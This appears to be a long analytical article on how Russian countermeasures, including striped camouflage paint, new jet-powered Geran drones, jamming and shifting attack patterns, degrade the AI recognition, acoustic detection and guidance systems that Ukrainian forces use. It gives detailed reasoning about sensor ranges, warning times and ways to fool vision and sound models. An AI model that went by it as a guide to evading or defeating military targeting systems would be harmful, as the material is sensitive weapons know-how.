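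Two Majors also described what seems to be the only public test of the stripes. It reported that the AI services Perplexity, Gemini and Grok easily identified the truck and also noticed the camouflage. That shows that software can recognize a striped truck, but these are huge general-purpose models, and a drone has to run its recognition model on a small onboard processor while flying. The channel claimed that the Hornet's "more primitive" machine vision would identify the truck too, but Charter 97's account mentions no test of the drone itself.

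Ukrainian commanders were just as dismissive, and had more reason to be. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, as saying on 3 June that his crews would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He gave no figures, and the first photographs of the painted vehicles were only days old. The Azov officer told TWZ that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet. He mentioned nets and men with shotguns every 50 metres along important roads, but not paint.

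Videos of burning striped trucks would show that the paint doesn't always protect a truck, but not whether it makes the software miss more of them. Ukrainian units publish videos of their hits, and they have no such video of a truck that the software missed.

Overall strike figures could mislead too. A Russian Telegram channel credited the Hornet with a "success rate above 80%", but France 24 did not report how the channel defined success. If the figure means the share of drones that hit something, it could stay above 80% while recall on striped trucks collapsed, because a drone that fails to detect a striped truck on a busy road can fly on and hit a green one. The paint would then shift the strike from one driver to another, and the army as a whole would gain little until most of its trucks had stripes.

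### What a human operator can and can't fix

Humphreys himself said that a human can easily detect the disguise, which is the most obvious objection to the stripes. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike, and the Azov officer said the same of his unit. He added that the software could carry out the whole attack alone, but that his corps' policy forbids it.

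However, a human who authorises every strike doesn't necessarily look at every truck. The operator can stop the drone from attacking something the model wrongly flagged, but will notice a truck the model missed only if they are watching the video. Shumlianskyi describes operators choosing among on-screen prompts that name the types of target detected, and RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's reported "choose-and-forget" attack could let one person oversee several drones.

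In a hypothetical example, a model alerts a drone operator to 90% of green trucks and 40% of striped ones. When she watches one drone's video, she notices 80% of trucks of either kind without an alert. If her mistakes and the model's are unrelated, together they find 98% of the green trucks and 88% of the striped ones. If she watches five videos and notices only 20% of trucks unaided, together they find 92% of the green trucks but only 52% of the striped ones.

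The stripes also catch her eye, which makes the paint less effective. If they raised the share of striped trucks she notices from 20% to 50%, the combined figure would be 70%. Paint like this could even backfire where operators still do most of the searching. In July 2026 the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab wrote that remote human operators still flew the battlefield drones. It expected such tactics to become common as AI took over more of the work.

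Jamming could make the paint more useful. Barros said that the Hornet can recognise a truck or armoured vehicle even when it has lost contact with its pilot. The pilot then can't spot a striped truck that the software misses. There is no public information on how often Ukrainian units let a drone continue an attack without contact, and Brave1's statement implies that they don't let it choose a target on its own.

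### Thermal cameras

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the stripes would give very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. A thermal camera records heat, and a painted pattern does not stop the engine from giving off heat. Newdick makes a similar point, especially about longer infrared wavelengths.

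This objection is good in general but weaker for the Hornet. Shumlianskyi reports that the drone carries two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one facing down. Russian reports of a thermal camera on it began only in early spring 2026 and described the camera as experimental. If most Hornets still lacked one in May, it made sense for Russia to use paint against them.

Paint may also affect a thermal image. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare specialist at the London defence institute RUSI, said it matters whether the paint itself reduces a vehicle's heat signature. Dark paint usually warms up more than white paint in sunlight, so the stripes might be faintly visible to a thermal camera. Nobody seems to have published thermal images of the trucks that would show either effect.

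### How long a pattern lasts

Humphreys expected any particular paint job to work only briefly. He told RFE/RL that Ukraine would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint and Ukraine would have to retrain again. Brave1 said that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and "we are continuously adapting too". It declined to give specifics, so its reply doesn't show that anyone had retrained a model on the stripes.

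Russia has an advantage in such a cycle because painting is quick, while the other side has to find enough striped trucks, label them, train the model, test it and load it onto drones. Varied training images are also hardest to collect when few trucks have stripes. If only 20 do, thousands of images will mostly be near-identical frames of the same 20 vehicles, and a model trained on them may learn to recognize those vehicles instead of striped trucks in general. Newdick mentions artificial examples as a way to speed up training, but he doubts how easily developers could keep up with an endless supply of new patterns.

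But a model trained on many striped trucks may learn to give less weight to surface colour, and the swirls would then fool it less than the stripes did. Newdick also suggests that Ukraine could train drones to look for the paint, which would be worse for Russia. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like it, so drones could treat any striped truck as hostile, whereas an ordinary green truck on a road full of civilian traffic would leave some doubt.

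Marijan thought the attempt made sense in a war of attrition, where small advantages add up and forcing the enemy to spend effort adapting is useful. By that reasoning, the paint could be worth its low cost even if it worked for only a few weeks, provided it didn't help human operators spot the trucks more than it hindered detection by software.

No public account appears to establish whether Russia painted many more trucks after June or abandoned the idea. The Economist covered the stripes in July, and the Texas lab's note on that article describes them as a current Russian tactic, but doesn't give a figure for how many trucks had them or how many survived. Russia was evidently not relying on paint alone. A Hornet crew told NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, that Russia was protecting its supply roads with mobile air defence groups and short-range missiles. Asked how well that worked, the crew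 said their strike statistics were the best answer.

### Catching the disguise and sparing civilian trucks

Ukraine could try to make its models recognize military trucks by looser criteria, but De Cubber warned against this. He said a model trained on military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses. Mistaking civilian vehicles for military ones is a real danger on these roads, because both use them.

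A model that ignores colour will be harder to fool with stripes, but it will also lose one of the few cues for telling army trucks from civilian ones. KAMAZ builds both, and from the air a green army truck and a white commercial one can have much the same outline.

In a hypothetical example that illustrates the size of the problem, a road carries 50 military trucks (30 green and 20 striped), 200 civilian trucks, and 750 cars that no model mistakes for trucks.

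| Invented model | Green trucks found | Striped trucks found | Civilian trucks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 200 | 90% |
| Loosened to accept any paint | 27 of 30 | 18 of 20 | 80 of 200 | 36% |
| Retrained on striped trucks | 27 of 30 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 200 | 88% |

The loosened model finds ten more military trucks than the original and flags 76 more civilian ones. An operator who must approve every strike would have to correctly reject 80 civilian trucks, perhaps while watching several videos, and a mistake could kill a civilian driver. A model retrained on the stripes finds the same ten additional trucks with two more false alarms than the original. But if Russia repaints the 20 trucks in a way the retrained model hasn't seen, the model may again find only eight of them.

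Retraining could put civilians at risk. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Developers could reduce that risk by adding pictures of boldly marked civilian trucks, labelled as civilian, to the training data and by checking false alarms on such trucks separately before release. These steps would take more time, during which Russian crews could repaint their trucks.

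## Recognising attack drones that keep changing

Russia's long-range attack drones have changed in almost every respect since 2022, whereas its supply trucks changed mainly in colour. Ukraine's models have to recognise the drones in flight by sound or picture. The basic design is the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone with a triangular wing and a buzzing piston engine, which flies hundreds of kilometres to a fixed target and explodes. Russia calls it the Geran-2 and builds it at two factories of its own.

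A new version of an attack drone can be harder for a trained model to recognise, stay beyond the range of a microphone or camera, or outrun the interceptor. Only the first problem is model decay, and new training data can do little about the other two.

### Paint, engines and dummies

CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* dates most of the changes. Black drones appeared in November 2023, painted to blend into the night sky. One factory painted the whole drone, while the other at first painted only the underside. At night the paint mostly makes the drones hard to see on camera, so a person watching the video would struggle too. In daylight a model trained on lighter drones might fail to recognise a black one, but training it on new pictures should fix that.

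The first jet-powered version, made in Iran, reached Ukraine in January 2024. Russia's own Geran-3 followed, but it used the old airframe, which was too weak for the higher speed, so Russia designed two new ones. The Geran-5, which looks more like a cruise missile, first flew in combat in early 2026. The Geran-4, which keeps a triangular wing, followed in May, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine’s defence intelligence details Russia’s new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone*.

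Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that by August 2026 Russia was producing more jet drones than piston ones, about 3,000 a month (Kyiv Independent (2026), *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*). A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said that month that most of the drones launched were still propeller-driven, although the jets' share reached two-thirds in some attacks (Rozouvan (2026), *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*).

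Reported speeds vary a lot. CSIS's *Shahed-238* lists the Geran-3's speed as 300 to 370 km/h with one engine and 550 to 600 km/h with another. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the Geran-4 can fly at up to 500 km/h and as high as 5,000 metres (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components*). The Geran-5 can reach 6,000 metres, but Kyiv Post's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Geran-5 Drone Can Fly 600 km/h, Carry 90 kg Warhead* reports that it has flown much lower in combat.

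Russia has also used decoys. In 2025 it began to mount weapons on Gerans, including an air-to-air missile for use against helicopters and interceptors. Within four months of the first such missile, some drones were carrying dummies. If a dummy looks exactly like a real missile, neither a person nor a model can tell them apart by sight, however much the model is trained.

| Change | First reported | What it mainly defeats | Would retraining help? |
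|---|---|---|---|
| Black paint | November 2023 | The camera, at night | Mostly in daylight |
| Jet engine's sound | January 2024 | The sound model | Yes |
| Jet speed | January 2024 | The interceptor and the warning time | No |
| New airframes | Early 2026 | Possibly the image model | Yes |
| Greater height | 2026, as a stated maximum | The microphone's range | No |
| Dummy missiles | By spring 2026 | The image model and often people | Only if the dummy looks different |

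The last two columns are inferences from how the sensors and models work. Nobody seems to have published a test that isolates the effect of any one change.

Russia gets better feedback from these drones than from its trucks. In November 2023 one Geran carried a mobile phone modem taped to its tail fin. Ukrainian analysts thought it reported the drone's position, so that operators could work out where the air defences were if the signal suddenly stopped. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version. A lost signal shows roughly where a drone went down, but not whether a microphone, a radar or a soldier had spotted it.

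### Zvook: a week to learn a new sound

Zvook (Ukrainian for "sound") is a network of listening stations that picks up low-flying drones and missiles where radar works poorly. In December 2022 it had 40 stations, according to AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors’ voices to detecting missiles* (2022). Part of the team came from Respeecher, a company that had cloned actors' voices for Hollywood.

At each station, a curved mirror focuses sound on a microphone, and a computer the size of a shoebox analyses it. Software for this task typically turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time, and processes it much as an image model processes a photograph. The model first separates possible threats from cars, birds and voices, then identifies the type of threat, such as a helicopter, a cruise missile or a drone with a petrol engine. Newer stations also measure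 the direction of the sound, so several together can work out the threat's position, course and speed.

The best-known performance figures come from CSIS's 2025 study of autonomous warfare. An alert usually appears within 12 seconds on Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map, and the false-positive rate is 1.6%. The study doesn't say who measured these figures, but they probably came from the developers. There seem to be no newer public figures for either measure.

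The 1.6% could be the share of sound clips wrongly flagged or the share of alerts that are wrong. If a station judged sound in nine-second clips, it would process 9,600 a day, and wrongly flagging 1.6% of them would produce about 150 false alarms per station per day. A national network could hardly work with that many, so the second reading is more likely. Either way, the figure doesn't measure how many drones the network misses.

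When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, CSIS reports. It then updates the software on all the stations remotely. Training, testing and the update add to the week of collection. The total delay presumably also depends on how often the new type flies, because a prototype that appears only twice may leave just a few minutes of sound.

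Even so, a week is short compared with the time Russia needs to change the sound. New parts can reach the front within a week: CSIS describes a Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, whose satellite receiver had been fitted on 8 October. But a new receiver doesn't change the engine noise. When one Russian factory replaced the Iranian engine, it used Chinese copies of the same German design, which probably sounded similar. The move to jet-powered drones did change the sound, but Russia only started setting up its own production line about a year after the first Iranian jet drone.

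A model that had not been trained on the jet-powered drones might still have detected them, because Zvook was already listening for cruise missiles and jet aircraft in 2022. It could have raised the alarm but misidentified the drone. That is a less serious error than missing the drone, though it might lead a crew to choose the wrong weapon.

### When the model is right and the warning is late

Faster drones leave less time for a warning even if the model makes no mistakes, so retraining cannot solve this problem. CSIS gives Zvook a range of 4.8 km for drones. Sound takes about 14 seconds to travel that far, and the alert may take another 12. A Geran-2 flying straight at a station at 240 km/h would still be 3 km away when the alert appeared, leaving about 46 seconds. A Geran-4 at 500 km/h would be 1.2 km away, leaving about eight. If the jet-powered Geran-4 is loud enough to be heard at 6.9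 km, the stated range for cruise missiles, there would be about 17 seconds. Stations further out along the route can warn earlier, so the network as a whole gives more warning than a single station.

Height has a similar effect. A station with a range of 4.8 km would cover only about 61% as much ground against a drone at a height of 3 km as against one flying very low. A drone at 5 km would be out of range even directly overhead.

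It is unclear how much of Ukraine the network covers. CSIS gave about 20,000 square kilometres, or 3% of the country. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), from NSATU, the NATO command that coordinates aid and training for Ukraine, gave 5% in January. In September, Euromaidan Press' *Zvook covers Ukraine’s skies for under €50 million* reported that the sensors cover Ukraine at 1,000 metres and below. The network may have grown very fast, or the article may have used "cover" loosely. The NATO paper isn't a firm basis for comparison either. It was prepared using AI tools and secondary sources, and it credits Sky Fortress, a separate acoustic network, with about 14,000 sensors but says that full national protection requires expanding to about 12,500.

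More recently, in November 2026, the Institute for the Study of War said that a silent final approach might let jet drones slip past some acoustic sensors (Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*). An adviser to Zelensky denied a rumour that the drones had an additional electric motor. A simpler way to make a drone quieter would be to cut the engine and glide. Microphones would then record little sound for the model to learn from.

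Missed attack drones are easier to discover than missed trucks, because they usually explode somewhere. If the stations along a drone's path keep their recordings, developers can find the sound the model missed and label it.

### Good in winter, worse in spring

The best public measurement of model decay on Ukrainian data comes from *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026), written by people connected with Zvook. They tested models on more than 300,000 nine-second recordings. They mainly aimed to detect small drones near the front, such as FPV drones and Mavic quadcopters. They used recordings of Shahed-type drones only as extra training data, so the scores don't measure how well the national network finds Shaheds.

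The recordings came from two kinds of microphone. One is mounted 10 to 40 metres up on communication towers, where the background noise is mostly wind, machinery and animals. The other is about a metre above the ground on the front line, among voices, music and engines. The researchers trained the models on recordings from field tests away from combat, then tuned them on winter recordings, some from combat zones. For the final test, they used only spring recordings from combat zones, made in places not used in training or tuning.

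| Model | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvook's existing model | Winter | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Zvook's existing model | Spring, in combat | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| The new pair of models | Winter | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| The new pair of models | Spring, in combat | 93% | 74% | 82% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only when both are high. The existing model missed about 6% of the small drones in winter and 40% in spring. But its precision in spring implies roughly 340 false alarms among some 52,000 clips that contained no small drone, a false-positive rate below 1%. A model can therefore have a low false-positive rate and still miss many drones, which is a good reason not to infer much from the 1.6%.

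The drop seems to come from natural change, like the snow that affected Maven, rather than from anything Russia did. The researchers found that the models represented the drones similarly in both seasons, but the background noise at the front very differently. The new locations may also have contributed.

More recordings of the same kind helped surprisingly little. The new pair of models scored 81% in spring when trained on only 441 clips of small drones, and 82% when trained on 4,648. The extra clips came from the same sort of field tests as the first ones, so they probably added few new backgrounds. Mixing background noise from both microphones into the training clips helped much more. At that stage of the work, it raised recall in spring from 45% to 77%, though precision fell from 87% to 74%. The value of Zvook's week of collecting may likewise depend more on how many different places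 it covers than on how many hours of recordings it yields.

The alarm threshold may explain part of the loss. Given one random clip with a small drone and one without, the new pair of models scored the clip with the drone higher about 97% of the time at near and medium distances, and 94% for distant drones. These models missed a quarter of the drones, so such good ranking suggests that many of the missed clips scored fairly high but fell below the threshold.

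The study also warns that shifts like these could cause missed detections or false alarms, "especially under adversarial tactics like sound mimicry", though it did not test mimicry. Russia could, for example, play engine noise through loudspeakers to trigger false alarms. Making a drone sound like something harmless would be harder, since it still needs an engine.

### How an interceptor follows its target

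Ukraine increasingly shoots down attack drones with other drones. In February 2026 these interceptors destroyed more than 10,000 fixed-wing drones, a record, according to a Ukrainian defence ministry statement carried by Unmanned Airspace. The total included Gerberas, cheaper drones that Russia often uses as decoys. Defenders can use up an interceptor on a Gerbera even when the model has correctly detected a drone.

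Typically, a radar or acoustic alert gives the crew a rough position, and a pilot flies the interceptor towards it until the target appears on camera. A recognition model can then find the target in the picture, or the pilot can select it and let target lock follow it while the software steers. Target lock should work fairly well on a redesigned drone, because it only has to match the object to how it looked a moment earlier. An interceptor that finds the target by itself depends more on how its recognition model was trained.

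At long range, a drone's image gives a model very little detail to work with. On a hypothetical thermal camera with a picture 640 pixels wide and a 30-degree field of view, a Geran-2, which has a wingspan of 2.5 metres, would be about six pixels wide at 500 metres and 30 pixels wide at 100 metres. The drone first appears as a warm speck against a cold sky, and its wing shape only becomes useful for recognition as it gets closer.

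The Geran-3's jet engine makes the drone easier to detect but harder for gun crews to shoot down. Colonel Artem Skurativskyi, a Ukrainian air defence officer, said that the engine gives off strong heat and that radar detects the drone easily. He added that mobile gun crews, which did very well against the older drones, have little effect against jets because of their speed (Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times*).

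A hypothetical interceptor flying at 350 km/h would take about 16 seconds to close a 500-metre gap when chasing a Geran-2 at 240 km/h. It could never catch a jet-powered Geran-4 at 500 km/h from behind. If the two met head-on, they would close the same distance in about two seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second would then give the recognition software about 64 frames, compared with nearly 500 in the Geran-2 chase.

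Approaching a Geran head-on could also cause a distribution shift. If most of the training footage came from chases, it shows Gerans from behind, so developers would need images from the front even if the drone's design had not changed.

There is little public evidence on how well the automatic modes worked in 2026. LB.ua (2026) reported in May that more than 100 companies were training over 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets, using combat data from the government's Brave1 Dataroom. Those figures, announced by the minister responsible for the projects, don't measure how well the models work. According to DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data*, the data covers different weather, times of day and sensors, and training on it makes target recognition significantly more accurate, but the article gives no figure. The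 February record can't be used to judge the automatic modes either, because it doesn't separate automatic interceptions from those a pilot flew by hand.

Russia's new airframes of 2026 are the most obvious change that would require new training images, particularly the Geran-5. It is shaped like a cruise missile, so a model trained on triangular wings is unlikely to recognise it. But no interceptor maker appears to have said publicly that a particular Russian change forced it to retrain its model.

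Overall interception rates can't show how well AI models recognise the drones. Skurativskyi put the rate for the older piston drones at 80 to 93%, depending on the size of the attack. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports that a third of the jet drones evaded interception in October 2026. The jet drones evidently get through more often, but their speed could explain the whole difference. Navigation faults may also affect interception rates. The monthly rate against Gerans rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% that May, and what appears to be a Russian technical report blamed a design flaw in a satellite antenna.

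Ukraine has also tried weapons that don't need to catch the drone. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen automated gun turrets near Kyiv that use computer vision and fire clouds of shrapnel into the path of jet drones on their final approach. Their software still has to recognise the target quickly and predict where it will be. The account is an expert's explanation of how the turrets work, not a measurement of how often they hit.

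### Forecasting attacks from past habits

In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced a tool designed to predict drone attacks near the front before the drones can be seen or heard. Model 13, which the Ukrainian armed forces developed with NATO, uses past data, the weather and the current situation to forecast how intense drone use will be, where and when drones are likely to appear, and which types. InternetUA's *Україна та НАТО створили дві ШІ-моделі для артилерії та прогнозування атак* (2026) reports that the developers tested the model on real data, refined it and prepared it for connection to the army's map systems. The ministry's announcement, as reported, includes no accuracy figure and no information on whether the test data came from a later period than the training data.

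If the test used old attacks, it measured how regular Russian habits were at the time. In a hypothetical case, 80% of evening attacks hit one sector, so the Ukrainians move their jamming teams there. Russian crews notice their losses and switch to the next sector. The tool would still score well on last month's data while sending the teams to the wrong place. This is concept shift, because the same time of day and weather now lead to an attack on a different sector.

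Russia can change a drone's launch time by giving an order, but a new engine has to be built in a factory. Russia also knows that the tool exists, since the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported on it in *Атаки российских дронов на Украину спрогнозируют с помощью ИИ* (2026) within a day of the announcement.

*From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) describes another model, which NATO is now adapting to analyse Russian troop movements. Its creator first built it to study endangered birds, which don't change their routes in response to published forecasts. NATO presents the project partly as a signal to Russian forces that it can watch and understand their patterns, which gives them a reason to change those patterns.

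A forecast's mistakes do at least show up quickly, often on the same day. Developers can then retrain it on Russia's new habits, provided Russia keeps to them long enough to leave a pattern. If a commander chose launch times at random, they would form no pattern to learn from. The part of the forecast based on weather should stay accurate for longer, because small drones fly badly in strong wind regardless of when their crews prefer to launch.

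## Jamming and automatic guidance on the final approach

An FPV drone relies on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying the camera's picture back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and a link fails when the noise drowns out the signal. Jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises an article by the journalist David Hambling.

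Drone makers have responded to jamming with small onboard computers that steer the drone over the last few hundred metres without the pilot. Some run a recognition model, while others only follow whatever the pilot has selected. New paint on a target is mainly a problem for drones that use a recognition model.

### How a drone loses its pilot

CSIS reports that Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 2,500 times as strong when it reaches the drone, because radio power falls with the square of the distance. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones.

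A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres. If it lost its link at that distance from the target and flew straight on, it might still hit a parked truck, but a truck moving at 40 km/h would have travelled 120 metres. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, in which the same truck moves 22 to 33 metres. Onboard guidance could therefore help with moving targets even without jamming.

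Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used guidance systems. Its display warns the pilot when noise is overwhelming the signal. The pilot can then switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. Once the pilot can see a target, they select it and the onboard computer flies the rest of the way. If the link is still working, the pilot can make small corrections, such as steering towards the thinner armour on a tank.

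Automatic guidance on the final approach works best when the jammer is close to the target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer complained in summer 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. Cruise mode might carry the drone past those jammers, but the pilot then needs video again to choose a target.

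### Following a patch of the picture

With target lock, the pilot puts a marker over a truck and flips a switch. The software stores that patch of the picture without identifying the object in it. In the next frame, it searches near the same place for the area that most resembles the stored patch, then measures how far that area is from where it should be in the picture. The flight software turns the drone to correct the difference, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

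A truck looks ten times as long at 50 metres as at 500, so the software keeps replacing the stored patch with a newer view during the approach. Each replacement can include a little of the background, and after many frames the lock may have drifted onto a bush. Replacing the patch less often reduces the drift, but the truck's apparent size or angle may then change so much that it no longer matches the patch.

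ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that CSIS describes, instead uses a recognition model trained on open-source data to detect objects including infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks. It locks on from 1 km away. Some products combine both methods. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the truck the pilot has chosen, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. New paint on the truck might make that outline less accurate without breaking the lock.

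The table gives the likely effects of common problems. They are inferences from how the software works, not test results.

| What happens | Target lock | Recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy repaints a truck before the attack | Little effect if the truck stands out | May miss or misname it |
| Netting blends the truck into a treeline | May drift onto the trees | May miss it |
| Smoke or a tree hides the truck briefly | May lose it or follow the smoke | Can find it again when it reappears |
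| Two similar trucks pass each other | May switch to the wrong one | May recognise both but not know which the pilot chose |
| The camera's picture is blurred or coarse | May lose the truck | May miss it |

Complaints from the front fit this division fairly well. The commander of a National Guard drone unit, who gave his name as Michael, told Hambling that the guidance his unit tested could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from the background. He said acquiring targets was especially difficult in summer, presumably because of the foliage. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, another drone commander, Heorhii Volkov, described a recognition error rather than a slipped lock, saying the software can mistake puddles with a metallic shine for vehicles. Volkov found the technology most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see.

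Sources disagree about how well automatic guidance handles moving targets. CSIS, drawing on manufacturers, reports that VGI-9 can hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h. But a pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it didn't cope well with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. A Ukrainian developer made a similar complaint in May 2025 and added that FPV cameras can't recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat.

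Differences between cameras may explain much of the disagreement about range. On a hypothetical camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 120-degree field of view, a seven-metre truck seen from the side at 500 metres would be about three pixels long. With a 30-degree field of view, it would be about 17. The wide view helps the pilot fly but gives the software very few pixels from which to recognise the truck. If the pilot can't pick out a truck until the drone is 300 metres away, the drone may already be within the jammer's range.

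### From 10–20% to 70–80%

Three publications compare success under manual control with success under automatic guidance: CSIS's interview-based study, the summary of Hambling's article, and a commentary by Kirichenko (2025) for the US Army War College's online journal.

| Source | By hand | With automatic guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | About 10–20% | About 70–80% | Interviews with officials, operators and manufacturers |
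| Euromaidan Press | Up to about 80% for a skilled, well-equipped pilot | 80% | A commander's estimate for the pilot, developers' claim for the guidance |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | No trial or dataset cited |

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, in which the same crews would attack similar targets with the guidance switched on or off at random and testers would count every drone launched. The ranges also may not be independent. Elsewhere in its study, CSIS gives 30 to 50% as the success rate of highly skilled pilots, the same range Kirichenko uses for drones without AI.

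The gain from automatic guidance depends heavily on the pilot's skill. CSIS says that the guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting success rate of 20%. From 10%, the rate would increase seven or eight times, and from a skilled pilot's 50%, only about one and a half times. CSIS also says that one or two drones can now achieve what used to take eight or nine. The success rates imply roughly the same reduction, so this may be the same estimate in another form.

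A comparison can also mislead if the two success rates are based on different sets of flights. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 60 get close enough for the pilot to see a target. If pilots steer the final approach by hand, 15 drones hit, or 15% of all launches. With automatic guidance, 45 hit, which is 75% of the drones that got close but 45% of all launches. A developer who compares 15% with 75% will report a fivefold gain when the true gain is threefold. None of the three publications specifies which flights it counts.

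Hit rates also depend on what counts as a hit. CSIS notes that crews accept a strike within a "reasonable radius", so a drone that reaches a tank but only damages it may count as a success. A human pilot aiming for the thin armour at the rear of the turret may miss more often and still destroy more tanks.

Automatic guidance probably does help an average crew when the jammer is near the target and the target stands out, but the size of the gain is much less certain. In *Too Critical to Fail*, his testimony to the US Congress, Patt (2024) also compared Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones, which had about 50% "efficiency", with units that depended on companies, which struggled to reach 20%. But he didn't define efficiency, and units with their own programmers may also have better pilots.

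Results can fall without any enemy adaptation. Viktor Sakharchuk, whose company Twist Robotics develops AI for drones, said Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had dropped sharply by June. He blamed a company for selling cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, saying that units configured them badly as a result. Sakharchuk has a commercial interest in that explanation, but a three-month decline may have causes other than model decay.

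No newer before-and-after range appears to be public. In 2025 Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, said that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, but he gave no figure. The closest figure from 2026 comes from the director of Aero Center, who said that automatic targeting captured less than half of targets because of camouflage. This figure seems to describe how often the software locks on to a target, so it doesn't contradict an 80% hit rate after a successful lock.

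### The box that vanished from Lancet videos

Russia's Lancet is a one-way attack drone that an operator normally guides by video. Ukrainian jamming had been cutting its control signal, and Russia presented onboard AI as the answer, according to Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?*. From autumn 2023, videos of Lancet operators' screens often showed the words "target locked" and a box that could move with the target. An early EurAsian Times report, *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets*, took a similar message as a sign that the drone could recognise targets on its own.

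The box was weak evidence for that, because ordinary target lock would show the same box. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* points out that a video can't even show whether the software was steering the drone or just highlighting the target for the operator.

Footage that appeared in late January 2024 showed a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. On 14 February Hambling wrote that the box and the message were missing from roughly two weeks of new videos. He concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it. Three specialists on drones and military technology told Breaking Defense that this was plausible or probably right. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

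Two weeks later, on 1 March, SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reported that Lancet screens were now showing the names of vehicles, such as the Leopard 2 tank, instead of the lock message. This suggests a different explanation, that the manufacturer, ZALA, had replaced the software. Both explanations could be true if ZALA withdrew a faulty version and replaced it soon after.

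Russia may also have hidden the box before publishing the videos, or the gap may have been partly chance. If a third of attacks normally showed the box, five videos in a row without it would occur about 13% of the time, and ten in a row about 2%. The published accounts don't include the number of videos Hambling watched. Still, chance wouldn't explain why vehicle names then appeared, so a software change seems the most likely explanation.

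By March 2025 Hambling thought the problems with the lock had been solved, and said Russia was using it in about a third of Lancet attacks. A year later, after a Lancet struck central Kyiv, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia had recently been working to add autonomous guidance with Nvidia processors (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s intelligence reports major upgrades to Russian Lancet drone*). This may be a more ambitious system than the 2023 lock, but that isn't clear from the report.

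None of these accounts attributes the missing box to a Ukrainian countermeasure. The strike on the debris looks more like the result of a slipped lock than of an outdated recognition model, so the Lancet is a poor example of model decay. If the newer software really does choose targets by the names it displays, Ukraine might be able to fool it with paint that would have had little effect on the older lock.

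### Excalibur shells and GPS

Weapons without a learned model can lose accuracy just as fast. Excalibur, an American artillery shell, uses GPS to steer towards coordinates the gun crew has programmed. GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can easily drown them out.

Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, told a House Armed Services subcommittee on 13 March 2024 that Excalibur shells had a 70% "efficiency rate hitting targets" when Ukraine first used them, and only 6% six weeks later, after Russia adapted its electronic warfare. A footnote in his testimony credits the figures to Jack Watling of RUSI. The testimony does not give the number of shells, the part of the front or the dates.

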